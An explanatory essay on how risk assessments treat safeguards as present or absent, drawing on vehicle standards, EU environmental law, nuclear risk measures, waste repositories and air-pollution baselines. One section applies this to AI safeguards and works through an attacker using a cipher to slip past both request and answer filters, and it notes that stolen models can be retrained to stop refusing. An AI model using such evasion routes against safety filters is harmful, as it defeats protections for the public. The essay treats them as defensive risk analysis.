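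Under ISO 26262, the international standard on the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, engineers first define the system to be assessed, called an "item", such as electric power steering. They then assess its hazards without the safety mechanisms inside it, including any that an earlier model already had. As with the factory press controls, ratings of severity, exposure and the chance of avoiding harm determine the required safety level, which here ranges from A to D (the strictest).

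Suppose the steering motor could turn the wheels by itself at motorway speed. The injuries could be fatal, the situation is common and few drivers could cope, so the level is D. If the engineers counted a monitor that cuts power to the motor fast enough for at least 99% of drivers to stay in control, the level would drop to B. The monitor would have to meet only the requirements for B, even though the lower rating depended on the monitor working. Engineers avoid this circularity by leaving internal mechanisms out of the rating.

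The risk assessment can take into account a protective system outside the item, such as a separate stability control, if that system is available and sufficiently independent of the steering. It also takes into account the driver's reactions, whereas the Department of Energy ignores those of its operators. This difference is reasonable because the car maker does not add the driver as a safeguard.

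Under European law on noise at work, whether ear protectors count in assessing a worker's exposure depends on the threshold being applied. Directive 2003/10/EC sets action values, which oblige an employer to act, and limit values, which exposure must never exceed. The upper action value is 85 decibels averaged over an eight-hour day, and the limit is 87. Employers must ignore ear protectors when they compare exposure with the action values, but count them when they compare it with the limit.

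A worker spends the day beside a machine at 95 decibels and wears ear protectors that reduce the noise by 20. The employer must run a programme to reduce the exposure, perhaps by enclosing the machine, because without the protectors it is above 85. The work can lawfully continue in the meantime because the protectors bring the exposure down to 75. If the protectors also counted when deciding whether a programme was needed, employers could hand them out and leave the machine as loud as before. If they never counted, the employer would have to cut the exposure immediately by other means or stop the job, even though the worker's ears were safe.

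### Mitigation and standard features in EU habitats law

Under the EU's 1992 Habitats Directive, whether a project feature counts as a safeguard can depend on why it was included. If a project is likely to have a significant effect on a protected site, the authorities must carry out an "appropriate assessment" and may generally approve the project only if it will not harm the site's integrity. They therefore begin with a screening stage to decide whether the project needs that assessment.

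In *People Over Wind* (C-323/17, 2018), the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a cable that would connect an Irish wind farm to the grid. Silt from the construction could have reached a river home to a rare freshwater mussel. The developer's consultants concluded at the screening stage that the project did not need an appropriate assessment, partly because its design included measures to protect the river.

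The court held that, at the screening stage, an authority may not take account of measures intended to avoid or reduce harm to the site. If a project needs such measures, the site is probably at risk, and the directive requires a full assessment when it is. The full assessment is also where the authority should thoroughly examine whether the measures will work. Counting them earlier would let developers avoid that assessment and would deprive the public of its right to take part. EPA leaves the well ban out of its baseline for much the same reason.

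An English judge took the opposite view in *Hart District Council v Secretary of State for Communities and Local Government* (2008). He saw no sensible reason to ignore protective measures already included in a project, and thought it common sense to encourage developers to include them as early as possible. This is a fair objection to the 2018 ruling, under which a developer who plans silt traps from the start must go through an assessment, just like one who plans none. But the traps still help the developer, because they count in the assessment itself.

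*Eco Advocacy* (C-721/21, 2023) concerned plans for 320 homes in Trim, an Irish town on the River Boyne. Parts of the river are protected, and the drainage system would remove pollutants from rainwater before it reached the river. The court allowed the authority to count such features at the screening stage if they were standard and inherent in that type of project, regardless of any effect on the protected site. This test is counterfactual because it depends on whether the developer would have installed the same drainage if the river had no protection.

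The same equipment can therefore count as mitigation in one project but not in another. Developers have an incentive to describe mitigation as part of the design. The builder of the cable might adopt a company manual that requires silt traps beside every trench, and then call them standard. A sensible authority would ask whether other builders use them, and whether this company uses them where no protected river is nearby. Planning rules that apply to every housing estate are much better evidence that a feature is standard than the developer's own description.

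Relabelling safeguards as standard features is not always harmful, since it could lead to silt traps beside every trench. But ordinary traps may be too coarse to protect a rare mussel, and counting them at the screening stage makes it less likely that anyone will discover the problem. The authority must still be satisfied that, with the standard features in place, the project is not likely to have a significant effect.

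### Where an AI model ends and its safeguards begin

An AI developer can add safeguards at several points. Before training, it can filter dangerous material, such as papers on making viruses more transmissible, out of the text the model will learn from. Later, it can train the model to refuse harmful requests. Once the model is in use, a separate program called an output classifier can block harmful answers. Staff can also vet users before giving them access and ban those who misuse the model.

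None of the rules above was written for AI models, but the distinctions they draw can be applied:

| Protection | Is it part of the model itself? | Must a program or person act when someone uses the model? | Might it exist for other reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | Yes | No | Partly, since developers also filter out spam and duplicates |
| Refusal training | Yes | No separate action | Not usually |
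| Output classifier | No | Yes | Not usually |
| User vetting | No | Yes, when granting access | Sometimes, as when a company's model is only for its staff |
| Account bans | No | Yes | Partly, since developers also ban accounts for fraud |

**Output classifiers and account bans** are fairly easy to categorize. A classifier has to run every time the model answers, so it is an active control, and a Department of Energy analyst would leave it out of the assessment. A ban is an intervention the operator makes only after somebody has noticed the misuse.

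Under the rule for cars, even the classifier's status depends on how the "item" is defined. If the item is the whole chat service, the classifier is an internal safety mechanism and the assessor must ignore it. If the item is the model alone, the classifier is external and the assessor may count it if it is sufficiently independent. A developer could therefore report a lower unmitigated risk by defining the item more narrowly.

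**User vetting** is an administrative control, which is a reason to assume it is absent. But the assessor has to assume some kind of user, just as the nuclear analyst has to assume some quantity of material. If only the staff of twenty hospitals can use a model, an estimate of what an anonymous stranger could do with it may not describe any actual user. However, someone who steals a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) can run it without vetting, classifiers or bans. Whether vetting can be an initial condition therefore depends on which accident the assessor is considering.

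**Refusal training** resembles a passive safety feature because it is part of the model's weights, so it has no separate switch and remains in a stolen copy. A nuclear contractor may keep a container in the analysis only after showing that it survives the accident. Similarly, a developer who wants to count refusals should have to show that they survive a person's attempts to get harmful help, which may well include tricking the model or retraining it to stop refusing.

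It is also unclear what remains when an assessor removes refusal training. Developers often teach a model to refuse during the same stage of training in which it learns to follow instructions. Without that whole stage, the model only continues the text it is given. Developers can instead train a "helpful-only" model to comply with requests, including harmful ones. A helpful-only model is more useful for testing, but it may differ from the released model in more than its refusals.

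**Filtering of training data** is the hardest to classify. It leaves the model with less dangerous knowledge in the first place, so it resembles a limit on radioactive material and, on that view, can stay as an initial condition. Under the reasoning in *People Over Wind*, an assessor would ignore a filter that the developer added to keep out virus research. Under *Eco Advocacy*, the assessor could take into account a general filter for poor-quality text that happened to remove the same papers, even though the two models could be identical. If every developer adopted the virus-research filter, it might also come to look like a standard feature.

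The choice can decide whether a developer needs further protection. Suppose a developer measures uplift, the increase in a person's ability to cause harm that comes from access to the model, as the rise in a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task. Its policy requires strict security and an output classifier if the uplift without safeguards is 10 percentage points or more. With invented figures:

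| What the assessor treats as part of the model | Uplift "without safeguards" | Does the policy require more protection? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither data filtering nor refusal training | 20 points | Yes |
| Data filtering only | 6 points | No |
| Data filtering and refusal training | 1 point | No |

All three rows describe the same released model. A developer who wanted to avoid the cost of a classifier would have a reason to describe the filtering as part of the design, just as the cable's builder had a reason to describe its silt traps as standard.

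The Department of Energy's requirement to protect whatever the assessment leaves in place would remove part of the advantage. A developer that relied on the figure of 6 would have to treat the filter as a formal safety control and check that it still worked for each new model. It would also have to control other ways the model could gain the missing knowledge, such as retraining on the papers that the filter removed or looking them up with a search tool. If the developer let customers retrain the model on their own documents, it could no longer rely on the figure of 6 and would have to assess the model again.

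Reporting both 20 and 6 would show a reviewer how much depends on the filter. But the 20 is difficult to obtain, because the filter can't simply be switched off in a finished model. The developer would have to train a second model on unfiltered text, which could be very expensive, or estimate the figure from a smaller model or from a copy retrained on the missing papers.

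## Calculating the effect of removing a safeguard

Once an assessor has chosen which safeguards to remove, the basic calculation is short. Suppose an AI service faces 10 serious attempts to cause harm each year. A filter on users' requests misses 5% of them, and another on the model's answers misses 10%. An attempt succeeds only if both filters miss it. If the filters' misses are independent, these invented figures imply that one attempt succeeds every twenty years on average.

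| Filters running | Successful attempts a year |
|---|---|
| Both | 10 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.05 |
| Answer filter only | 10 × 0.10 = 1.0 |
| Request filter only | 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 |
| Neither | 10 |

### Three importance measures

Nuclear engineers have long experience with tables like this one. In a probabilistic risk assessment, they list the combinations of failures that would cause an accident, estimate how likely each failure is, and add up the results. They then rank the parts of the plant with "importance measures". Two analysts at the Finnish nuclear regulator, Laitonen and Niemelä, in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, write the total risk as

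R = aX + b

Here X is the probability that one particular part fails, aX is the risk from every combination of failures that includes that part, and b is the risk from all the others. For the request filter, X is 0.05 and a is 1.0. The remainder b is zero, because no attempt succeeds without getting past the filter. The three common measures are:

- risk achievement worth = risk with the safeguard failed ÷ actual risk = (a + b) / (aX + b)
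- Birnbaum importance = risk with the safeguard failed − risk with a perfect safeguard = a
- Fussell-Vesely importance = share of the actual risk that involves the safeguard's failure = aX / (aX + b)

| Measure | Request filter | Answer filter |
|---|---|---|
| Risk achievement worth | 1.0 ÷ 0.05 = 20 | 0.5 ÷ 0.05 = 10 |
| Birnbaum importance | 1.0 − 0 = 1.0 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |
| Fussell-Vesely importance | 0.05 ÷ 0.05 = 1 | 0.05 ÷ 0.05 = 1 |

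An assessor may remove a safeguard on paper to judge what would happen if it were lost, to measure how much it contributes, or to decide how much protection the system needs. Risk achievement worth measures the effect of losing a safeguard. For the request filter it is 20, because the risk would be 20 times as high without the filter. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), recommended this measure for deciding which features most need maintenance and reliability checks.

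Birnbaum importance comes closest to measuring a safeguard's contribution, but it needs a correction because it doesn't depend on how well the safeguard works. Haugen and Rausand note in *Importance of Basic Events* that this may count as a weakness. A request filter that missed everything would still score 1.0, although it contributed nothing. For a filter that catches 95% of attempts, multiplying the score by that share gives 1.0 × 0.95 = 0.95, the difference between 1.0 successes a year without the filter and 0.05 with it.

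A safeguard's Fussell-Vesely importance is the fraction of the remaining risk that perfecting it would remove. This can help determine how much protection a system needs, but only if the system already has some. Both filters score 1 because a successful attempt has to get past both, so perfecting either would reduce the risk to zero. The original design decision still depends on the risk with neither filter running, which is 10 successful attempts a year. A company that will tolerate 0.1 a year has to cut that by a factor of 100, and two independent filters cut it by a factor of 200.

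Risk achievement worth and Fussell-Vesely importance are ratios, so they can change for a part even when the part itself hasn't changed. Laitonen and Niemelä give the example of a system with a pump, a valve and a pipe in a row, which fails with a probability of about 0.01. Adding a second pump and valve alongside the first pair lowers that probability to about 0.00002, but it raises the pipe's risk achievement worth from about 99 to about 47,000 because the actual risk is the denominator. The pipe's Birnbaum importance stays at 1.00. Laitonen and Niemelä therefore prefer to report Birnbaum importance together with the part's own failure probability.

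The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of experts that advises the NRC, described two further limitations in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000). First, the cut-off points are somewhat arbitrary. Some applications ranked a part as highly significant if its risk achievement worth was above 100, or above 2 with a Fussell-Vesely importance over 0.005. Others used different numbers, and nobody knew how these cut-offs related to the frequency of core damage. Second, analysts usually calculate the measures for one part at a time, but a group of parts may matter even if no single part in it does. Switching off only the request filter adds 0.95 successes a year and switching off only the answer filter adds 0.45, but switching off both adds 9.95, far more than the sum of 1.4.

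### When one trick defeats both filters

An attacker might write a request in cipher and ask for the answer in the same cipher. If neither filter can decode the cipher, the request and the answer both get through. This is a common-cause failure, which the NRC's glossary of risk terms defines as the failure of two or more components as a result of a single shared cause. For example, bad fuel could stop two diesel generators.

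Suppose that 2% of attempts use the cipher and defeat both filters, while the filters' overall miss rates stay at 5% and 10%. In a hundred years there are 1,000 attempts, of which 20 use the cipher. Among the other 980, the request filter misses 30 and the answer filter misses 80. If those misses are independent, both filters miss about 980 × (30/980) × (80/980) = 2.4 of these attempts. The total is 22.4 successes in a hundred years, or 0.22 a year. That is more than four times the earlier figure of 0.05 and over the company's limit of 0.1.

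The filters' miss rates, 5% and 10%, are not enough to calculate how many attempts would succeed. The number could be anywhere from zero a year, if the filters never missed the same attempt, to 0.5 a year, if the answer filter missed everything that the request filter missed. To narrow the range, testers have to run the same attempts against both filters and record which ones get past both.

Switching a filter off does not reveal the shared weakness either. With the request filter off, the answer filter still misses 10% of all attempts, so 1.0 attempts a year still succeed. The figure is also unchanged with only the request filter on (0.5) and with neither on (10). In the first table, only the row with both filters on has changed. The request filter's risk achievement worth has fallen from 20 to 1.0 ÷ 0.2245 = 4.45. The ratio is smaller only because more attempts now succeed when both filters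 are on. Losing the request filter would lead to as many successes as before, but a manager might wrongly conclude from the lower ratio that the filter now matters less.

Fussell-Vesely importance is more helpful here if the analyst lists the cipher as a separate failure. The cipher accounts for 0.2 of the 0.2245 successes a year, or 89%, and coincidental misses for the other 11%. Perfecting one filter against everything except the cipher would therefore leave most of the risk in place.

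This matters when the company decides how to improve a filter. Suppose engineers cut the request filter's miss rate from 5% to 4%, so that it catches 10 more attempts in every 1,000. If those 10 are ordinary attempts, the answer filter would have caught about nine of them anyway, and about 0.22 attempts a year still succeed. If all 10 use the cipher, that number falls to about 0.12, even though the reported miss rate is the same.

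### Switching a filter off and seeing it fail

One way for the company to assess how well the answer filter works without the request filter is to suppose that a manager switches the request filter off on a date chosen in advance. The answer filter would then receive all 10 attempts a year and miss 10% of them, so one attempt a year would succeed.

Alternatively, an analyst could collect the attempts that the request filter missed. It misses 50 of every 1,000 attempts, and the answer filter misses 22.4 of those 50, or about 45%.

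The percentages differ because the missed attempts are not typical. Only 2% of all attempts use the cipher, but 20 of the 50 that get past the request filter do (40%). When the request filter misses an attempt, that is evidence that the attempt is of a kind the answer filter will miss too, whereas a manager's decision to switch the request filter off is not evidence about the attempts.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, has a notation for this distinction between intervening and observing. He writes "do" for a value that somebody sets from outside, regardless of what would normally have caused it:

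P(answer filter misses | do(request filter off)) = 0.10

P(answer filter misses | request filter missed) = 0.45

The 4.5 successes would occur over twenty years, the time the request filter takes to miss ten attempts at 0.5 a year. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.45 gives the residual risk with both filters on, about 0.22 successes a year.

A safety case needs the 1.0 figure for decisions about the request filter, such as whether to take the filter down for maintenance or offer a version of the service without it, and for measuring what the filter contributes.

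Any argument that treats the answer filter as a backup should use the 45% figure. The share of attempts that succeed is then 5% × 45%, or about 2.2%, rather than the 0.5% an author would get by multiplying 5% by 10%. If staff find an attempt that got past the request filter, they should look for harm straight away, because the chance that it also got past the answer filter is nearly one in two.

Sometimes a safeguard breaks down and nobody yet knows why. NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for its risk analysts, contains a worked example with three emergency diesel generators, any one of which is enough. Each has a 2.7% chance of failing while it runs. If their failures were independent, all three would fail with a probability of about 0.00002. NRC estimates from operating experience that roughly 1.1% of failures involve two generators and 0.35% involve all three,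 and it calculates the probability of losing all three through a combination that includes a shared cause:

| State of the first generator | Common-cause probability of having no generator |
|---|---|
| In its normal state | 0.000105 |
| Out for planned maintenance | 0.000248 |
| Has failed | 0.00391 |

Taking a generator offline for planned maintenance is an intervention. It raises the probability that the plant loses power because a shared failure of the other two generators is now enough to cause an outage. Learning that a generator has failed is an observation, and it raises the probability far more, to 0.00391, or 37 times the normal value. Most of that probability comes from the 0.35% chance that whatever stopped the first generator will also stop the other two.

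These figures leave out the chance that the remaining two generators fail separately, which is about 0.0007. Adding it brings the total to about 0.0009 during planned maintenance and 0.0046 after an observed failure, which is about five times as high.

The result also depends heavily on whether the analyst treats the first generator as failed or only deteriorated. If it has deteriorated and its chance of failing rises from 2.7% to 10%, the model increases the common-cause probability only from 0.000105 to 0.000116. NRC explains that its current models allow only one failure probability for the whole group, so deterioration in one generator barely affects the estimate for shared failures.

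### Whether a successful test rules out a shared cause

Plant operators often object to the higher figure. After one generator fails, they test the others, find that they run, and argue that the cause cannot have been shared. They may also show that the other generators don't contain the type of part that broke.

NRC rejected both arguments in 2018, in its *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure*. NRC looks for the cause in the organisation, such as careless control of procedures. The same carelessness might leave one valve with a wrongly set switch and another with badly installed packing, so checking the second valve's switch proves little. A successful test is also weak evidence, because the other generators would nearly always pass. Even after a failure, the common-cause probability in the example is below 0.4%.

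NRC's analysts count observed failures as failures but treat observed successes as partly luck. If they treated equipment that worked as certain to have worked, they would calculate zero risk for every event that ended without core damage, and NRC could not tell a serious lapse from a trivial one.

This is a sound way to grade a lapse afterwards, but less clearly a sound way to decide whether a plant can safely keep running now. A passed test must be some evidence against a shared cause, though perhaps only weak evidence. Bäckström, He and colleagues (2026) describe a different practice in *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications*. They work for a company that sells risk software, including a program for monitoring a running plant. When users record a successful test of related components, the program excludes common-cause failure from the calculation. That seems to go too far in the other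 direction, since a short test may not reveal a fault caused by poor maintenance.

For the AI service, testing the answer filter on a fresh sample of ordinary attempts would be even less informative. The filter's measured miss rate would be close to normal, because very few of those attempts would use the cipher. The testers need to use the attempts that the request filter missed.

Bäckström and colleagues also show that risk achievement worth itself has several versions once components share causes of failure. Their software lets the analyst leave the probability of shared failures as it was, update it in light of the observed failure, or assume that every shared failure involving the component has happened. Applied to the request filter, these options give very different results:

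| Treatment of shared failures | Successes for every 10 attempts | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|
| Left unchanged | 1.0 | 4.45 |
| Updated after the failure | 4.5 | 20 |
| Assumed to have happened | 10 | 45 |

The first row describes a deliberate shutdown, and the second describes an observed miss. The last row is far too pessimistic for the loss of one filter but suits an analysis that removes the whole filtering system. A risk achievement worth of 20 in a safety case is hard to interpret unless the author states how the calculation treated shared causes.

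### Reactions to the loss of a safeguard

The 1.0 successes a year with the request filter off rests on an assumption that nothing else changes. Importance measures have the same limitation. Haugen and Rausand point out that the analyst who calculates Birnbaum importance holds all the other probabilities constant. People and equipment may not stay constant, and their reactions can push the figure either way:

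successes = attempts × miss rate of the answer filter × share that staff fail to stop

People who know that a safeguard is gone may take more care, just as operators of a press without a cage may keep their hands farther away. If the company's staff watch accounts more closely while the request filter is off, and stop 30% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, the figure falls from 1.0 to 0.7.

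Attackers may also hear that the request filter has been removed. If the number of attempts triples to 30 a year, 3.0 succeed. In that case, part of the filter's value was that it deterred attempts. A tester who sends a fixed set of harmful requests with the filter off would not measure this deterrent effect.

The remaining safeguard may also miss more attempts because it has more to check. Suppose the answer filter passes doubtful cases to human reviewers. Without the request filter to remove most of the suspicious traffic, the reviewers have to hurry, and the answer filter's miss rate rises from 10% to 25%. At that rate, 2.5 of the original 10 attempts would succeed, or 7.5 if there were 30 attempts. Even if staff still stopped 30% of those 7.5, 5.25 would succeed.

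All of these reactions result from switching the filter off, so in Pearl's terms they are part of the effect of the intervention. Someone who only wants to know what the filter itself does can reasonably hold them fixed, but anyone deciding whether to withdraw it should include them, even though the estimates will be much rougher.

Claims about extra care deserve particular suspicion because they lower the estimated risk and are easy to make. The NRC's handbook generally gives no credit for people restoring a lost function unless they would have enough time, a signal that something was wrong, sufficient resources, and a procedure or training. By that standard, a company that claims the 30% reduction should be able to point to an alarm, staff on duty, and written instructions.

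The effect also depends on how long the safeguard is missing. If the filter is off for only a week, attackers may not notice, and the outage would then add (1.0 − 0.22) × 7/365 = 0.015 expected successes. The NRC likewise multiplies the increase in risk by the time a component was out of action, usually including repair time.

### Removing barriers at Yucca Mountain

The United States planned for many years to bury highly radioactive waste under Yucca Mountain, a ridge in the Nevada desert. Several barriers would protect people living nearby. Little rainwater would reach the tunnels, metal packages would keep it away from the waste, and the surrounding rock would slow whatever escaped. The barriers would have to work for thousands of years, so nobody could measure the effect of removing one, and the project's analysts calculated it with a computer model instead.

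In *"One-On" Style Performance Analysis to Evaluate Barrier Performance*, Mehta, Lee and colleagues (2002) modeled a repository without its natural and engineered barriers, then added the barriers in sequence. At each step of this "stylized" analysis, they calculated the effect on the mean annual radiation dose to compare the barriers' importance. The opposite method starts with the complete repository and removes one barrier at a time.

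The NRC, which would have had to license the repository, built its own model. Its staff assessed how well the barriers reduced water flow and delayed the movement of radioactive material. They used the results to judge which topics mattered most in their review of the Department of Energy's safety assessment.

A barrier's apparent value depends on how it is calculated. With neither filter, 10 attempts succeed a year. If the request filter is added first, it prevents 9.5 of them, and the answer filter prevents another 0.45. If the answer filter is added first, it prevents 9.0, and the request filter prevents only another 0.95. Removing the request filter from the complete system always gives the smaller of its two figures.

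For the same reason, removing a repository's barriers one at a time can make each one look dispensable. If the rock and the metal packages both work well, losing either one may hardly affect the dose. A repository with several good barriers is supposed to behave like this, since several of them have to perform poorly before the risk changes much. But a reader who concluded from these small effects that none of the barriers mattered would be making the mistake that ACRS described for reactor parts.

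Shared weaknesses are a more serious objection. If more water reached the tunnels than expected, it could corrode the packages sooner, dissolve more of the waste and carry it away faster. If an analyst removes the packages from the calculation but leaves the amount of water unchanged, the result describes how the rock performs in favourable conditions. This is equivalent to using the filter's 10% miss rate when the risk may depend on the 45% rate.

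Removing barriers in pairs or larger groups would answer the objection about small effects, but it would not reveal a weakness that the barriers share. With both filters off, 10 attempts succeed whether or not anyone has found a cipher that defeats both. To find a shared weakness, the analyst has to model its cause, by increasing the water and letting every barrier respond. A model of the whole repository can do this if it passes the same simulated water from one barrier to the next. It does not protect against the scientists' own mistakes, such as a misunderstanding of corrosion that makes them overrate several metal parts at once.

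## Assuming that a law or institution will disappear

The rock and metal barriers at Yucca Mountain would have contained the waste, well or badly, even after everyone had forgotten about them. Institutional controls, such as guards or a ban on drilling, work only while somebody pays for and enforces them, so nuclear regulators have had to decide how long an assessor may count on them.

### The 100-year limit for radioactive waste

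Two American rules for radioactive waste limit reliance on institutional controls to 100 years. EPA's standard for spent fuel and other long-lived waste, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Assurance requirements*, requires operators to maintain active controls for as long as practicable, but assessors cannot count on them for more than 100 years after disposal. NRC's rule for low-level waste, in FindLaw's *Institutional requirements*, counts the 100 years from the day the site passes to its long-term owner. After those 100 years, the assessor must consider people who dig or drill into the waste without knowing it is there. EPA's Superfund assessors are stricter and leave institutional controls out of the assessment from the first day.

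EPA explained its 100-year limit in the Federal Register in 1985. The waste stays dangerous for thousands of years, and EPA did not think anyone could rely on surveillance for that long. It had proposed to count active controls for "a few hundred years", but many commenters thought that too generous, so EPA went back to the 100 years it had suggested in 1978, which commenters had generally supported. EPA seems to have chosen the number more because of that support than because of any estimate of how long institutions last.

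The number of years a site is assumed to be guarded can greatly affect how much waste it may hold. Caesium-137, a common ingredient of low-level waste, loses half its radioactivity about every 30 years. Suppose that someone who built a house on a disposal site the day it closed would receive 4,000 millirem a year from caesium. If guards kept people from building there for 100 years, the dose would fall to 4,000 × 0.5^(100/30), or about 400 millirem a year. After 300 years it would be about 4. If the tolerable dose were 500 millirem a year, a site that could count on 300 years of guards could take about a hundred times as much caesium as one that could count on 100. The difference would hardly matter for plutonium-239, which has a half-life of about 24,000 years, because 99.7% of it remains after a century.

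The 500 figure comes from NRC's *Integrated Low-Level Radioactive Waste Disposal*, an earlier staff draft of new rules that would cap an unwitting intruder's dose at 500 millirem a year and a member of the public's at 25. A limit twenty times as high is easier to defend if intrusion is unlikely, although the intruder assessment assumes that intrusion happens. The draft also explains that operators get credit for only 100 years, even where a regulator requires a longer programme.

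### Markers, records and the case for salt

EPA gives more credit to passive controls, such as markers and archives, than to guards. It argued in the Federal Register that ignoring passive controls altogether could lead to worse repositories. Salt formations are particularly good at keeping waste away from groundwater, but they are easy to mine and often lie near other resources. An assessor who had to assume that nobody would ever recognise a repository would find salt dangerous and might choose a rock that leaked more.

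EPA also thought that warnings would reach the relevant people. Disturbing a deep repository takes an organised effort, and a drilling company is more likely to consult records than a family digging a garden over a shallow trench. But EPA noted that drillers sometimes enter areas they would have avoided if they had obtained and understood the existing information. The later rule for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in New Mexico, lets the operator claim that passive controls make intrusion less likely, but for no more than several hundred years. According to J. J. Keller's *Passive institutional controls*, the operator may never assume that these controls rule out intrusion.

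EPA was less cautious in one respect, because it let assessors disregard groundwater in a "controlled area" of up to 100 square kilometres around a repository when they checked compliance with most of EPA's limits. It expected markers and records to keep incompatible activities out of that area, but admitted that such controls were not infallible. The area's boundary therefore depends partly on an institution, even in calculations that cover 10,000 years.

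### What drilling does to a repository

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant stores plutonium-contaminated waste from weapons production in a bed of salt about 650 metres down. Oil and gas companies drill in the same region. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Active institutional controls* repeats the 100-year limit on relying on such controls for this site, so the Department of Energy's 1996 application assumed that no drilling would occur during the first century but that it would occur afterwards.

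Because nobody knows how often people will drill in the year 5000, EPA told the Department to use the region's drilling record for the previous hundred years, which works out to about 47 boreholes per square kilometre over 10,000 years. The waste occupies roughly 0.13 square kilometres, so about six would hit it. The Department simulated many possible futures with boreholes at random times and places. For each future, it added up the waste that drillers would bring to the surface, the contaminated brine that might flow up the hole, and any contamination that groundwater carried away later.

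EPA's standard allows at most a 1 in 10 chance that releases over 10,000 years will exceed the basic limit, and at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that they will exceed ten times that limit. The Department calculated that drilling would account for almost all of the release and that the totals would be well within both limits. EPA certified the repository in 1998.

The Department had also asked to assume that markers and records would prevent 99% of drilling between the years 100 and 700, but EPA refused. The assumption would have lowered the expected number of boreholes only from about 6 to about 5.7, because 600 years is a small part of 10,000. Boreholes drilled in those early years matter somewhat more than later ones, since the waste is then more radioactive, but the repository could pass without the assumption.

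This is more informative than simply assuming that the guards vanish, because the Department had to say what people would do without them and how often. It took the rate from a record that others could check. That record could still be a poor guide, since people might never drill there if they had stopped using oil, or might drill far more if they wanted something else from the salt.

A safeguard can be worth maintaining, and can even be required, when the risk calculation leaves it out. Several states asked EPA to require monitoring of repositories after disposal. EPA agreed, but added that plans for monitoring should never excuse less care in choosing and building the site.

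### The 2026 proposal on low-level waste

NRC is rewriting its rules for low-level waste in a way that would make the assumptions about intruders more important. In June, NRC (2026) proposed a way to license disposal of the most radioactive category, Greater-Than-Class-C waste. Under the existing rules, this waste is meant to go to a deep repository that nobody has built. NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said nearly 80% of it by volume might be suitable for burial near the surface, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Charts a Disposal Path for Nuclear Waste*.

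NRC's *Meeting Summary of the July 14, 2026, Public Meeting* (2026) does not list the 100-year limit among the main changes. Facilities that take the new waste or large amounts of long-lived material would have to carry out technical assessments of long-term safety, while others would follow simpler requirements. One participant objected that a required safety case would duplicate other parts of a licence application. The executive order behind the revision calls for final rules within 18 months (NRC, 2026), which means by November 2026. NRC's separate proposal on fusion machines would also introduce an intruder assessment for waste disposal sites.

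Andrea Kock, who directs NRC's work on nuclear materials, told reporters that disposal would be safer than leaving this waste scattered among reactors, hospitals and factories. A reader who looks only at the intruder's dose can easily miss that comparison. A disposal site has to pass a test which assumes that active control fails after a certain date. Storage at a hospital relies on active control every day but doesn't have to meet that test, and would fail it badly.

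### A world with the air pollution rules of 1970

To estimate what a law has achieved, economists imagine the past without it, much as a repository's assessor imagines a future without an institution. When Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990, it told EPA to find out whether the law had been worth its cost, and EPA published its findings in *The Benefits and Costs of the Clean Air Act, 1970 to 1990* (1997).

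EPA compared a version of those twenty years that followed the actual record with one in which the economy grew but federal, state and local pollution controls stayed as they had been in 1970. For each version, its analysts estimated economic activity, then emissions, then air quality, then illness and death. They put a dollar value on the differences and compared the total with what companies and governments had spent on compliance.

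By 1990, sulphur dioxide emissions were about 40% lower than in the scenario without new controls, and lead emissions were 99% lower. EPA estimated that the controls prevented about 205,000 early deaths in 1990. Its central estimate of the benefits over the whole period was $22.2 trillion in 1990 dollars (range $5.6 trillion to $49.4 trillion). Compliance cost about $0.5 trillion.

Without a federal law, states and companies would probably have cut some pollution over those twenty years anyway, and part of the $22.2 trillion would be due to them. California already had its own car standards, and people were getting richer and less willing to put up with smoke. Indur Goklany argued in *Clearing the Air* (1999) that some kinds of air pollution had been falling before 1970, partly because households were giving up coal. EPA acknowledged that assuming a freeze was a simplification.

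We can work out how much this matters without knowing what the states would have done. If they would have achieved half of the benefits, the federal law would be responsible for about $11 trillion, still more than twenty times the full cost. If we accept EPA's dollar values, benefits would equal costs only if about 98% of the improvement would have happened anyway, or about 91% at the low end of EPA's range. This comparison understates the law's net benefit, because it counts the full cost against the law even though states would also have had to pay to cut pollution themselves.

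The objection therefore seriously weakens the $22.2 trillion figure as a measure of what the federal law achieved, but it barely affects the conclusion that the pollution controls were worth having. It would matter far more for a rule whose benefits only slightly exceeded its costs. The figure could also be too low, because without a national minimum, some states might have weakened their 1970 rules to attract factories.

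### Measuring a repeal after assuming it

A government that wants to abolish a rule has to choose a baseline too. Suppose a rule requires the paper mill to run its scrubber, which cuts its sulphur dioxide emissions from 300 tonnes a year to 60. The government proposes to replace that rule with one that only requires slightly cleaner fuel, under which the mill would switch off the scrubber and emit 290 tonnes.

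| Baseline | Baseline emissions (tonnes a year) | Reported effect of the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Existing rule in force | 60 | 290 − 60 = +230 |
| Existing rule assumed repealed | 300 | 290 − 300 = −10 |

In the second row, the government treats the repeal as if it had already happened, so the comparison leaves out the repeal's harm and the weaker rule looks like an environmental measure.

EPA's treatment of the Clean Power Plan was close to this. The plan, issued in 2015, would have limited carbon dioxide from existing power stations, but the Supreme Court suspended it in 2016 before it took effect. In 2018 EPA proposed a much weaker replacement, the Affordable Clean Energy rule, which aimed to make coal-fired power stations more efficient. EPA compared the replacement with the Clean Power Plan and, in one scenario, projected 470 to 1,400 more early deaths a year by 2030, because coal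 plants would run more and emit more fine particles.

The final analysis in 2019 measured the replacement against a future without the Clean Power Plan. With that baseline, the same kind of rule was projected to reduce carbon dioxide emissions by about 11 million short tons in 2030 and bring net benefits of $120 million to $730 million a year, and the additional deaths no longer appeared in the results.

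EPA argued for the change on the grounds that gas and renewable power had become so cheap that it expected the industry to meet the plan's targets even without the plan, so repeal would cost nothing. That forecast was reasonable, since the plan aimed to cut emissions to 32% below their 2005 level by 2030, and power stations had roughly reached that level by 2019. The plan had also never operated, so it was harder to say what "the existing rule" meant than it is for the mill.

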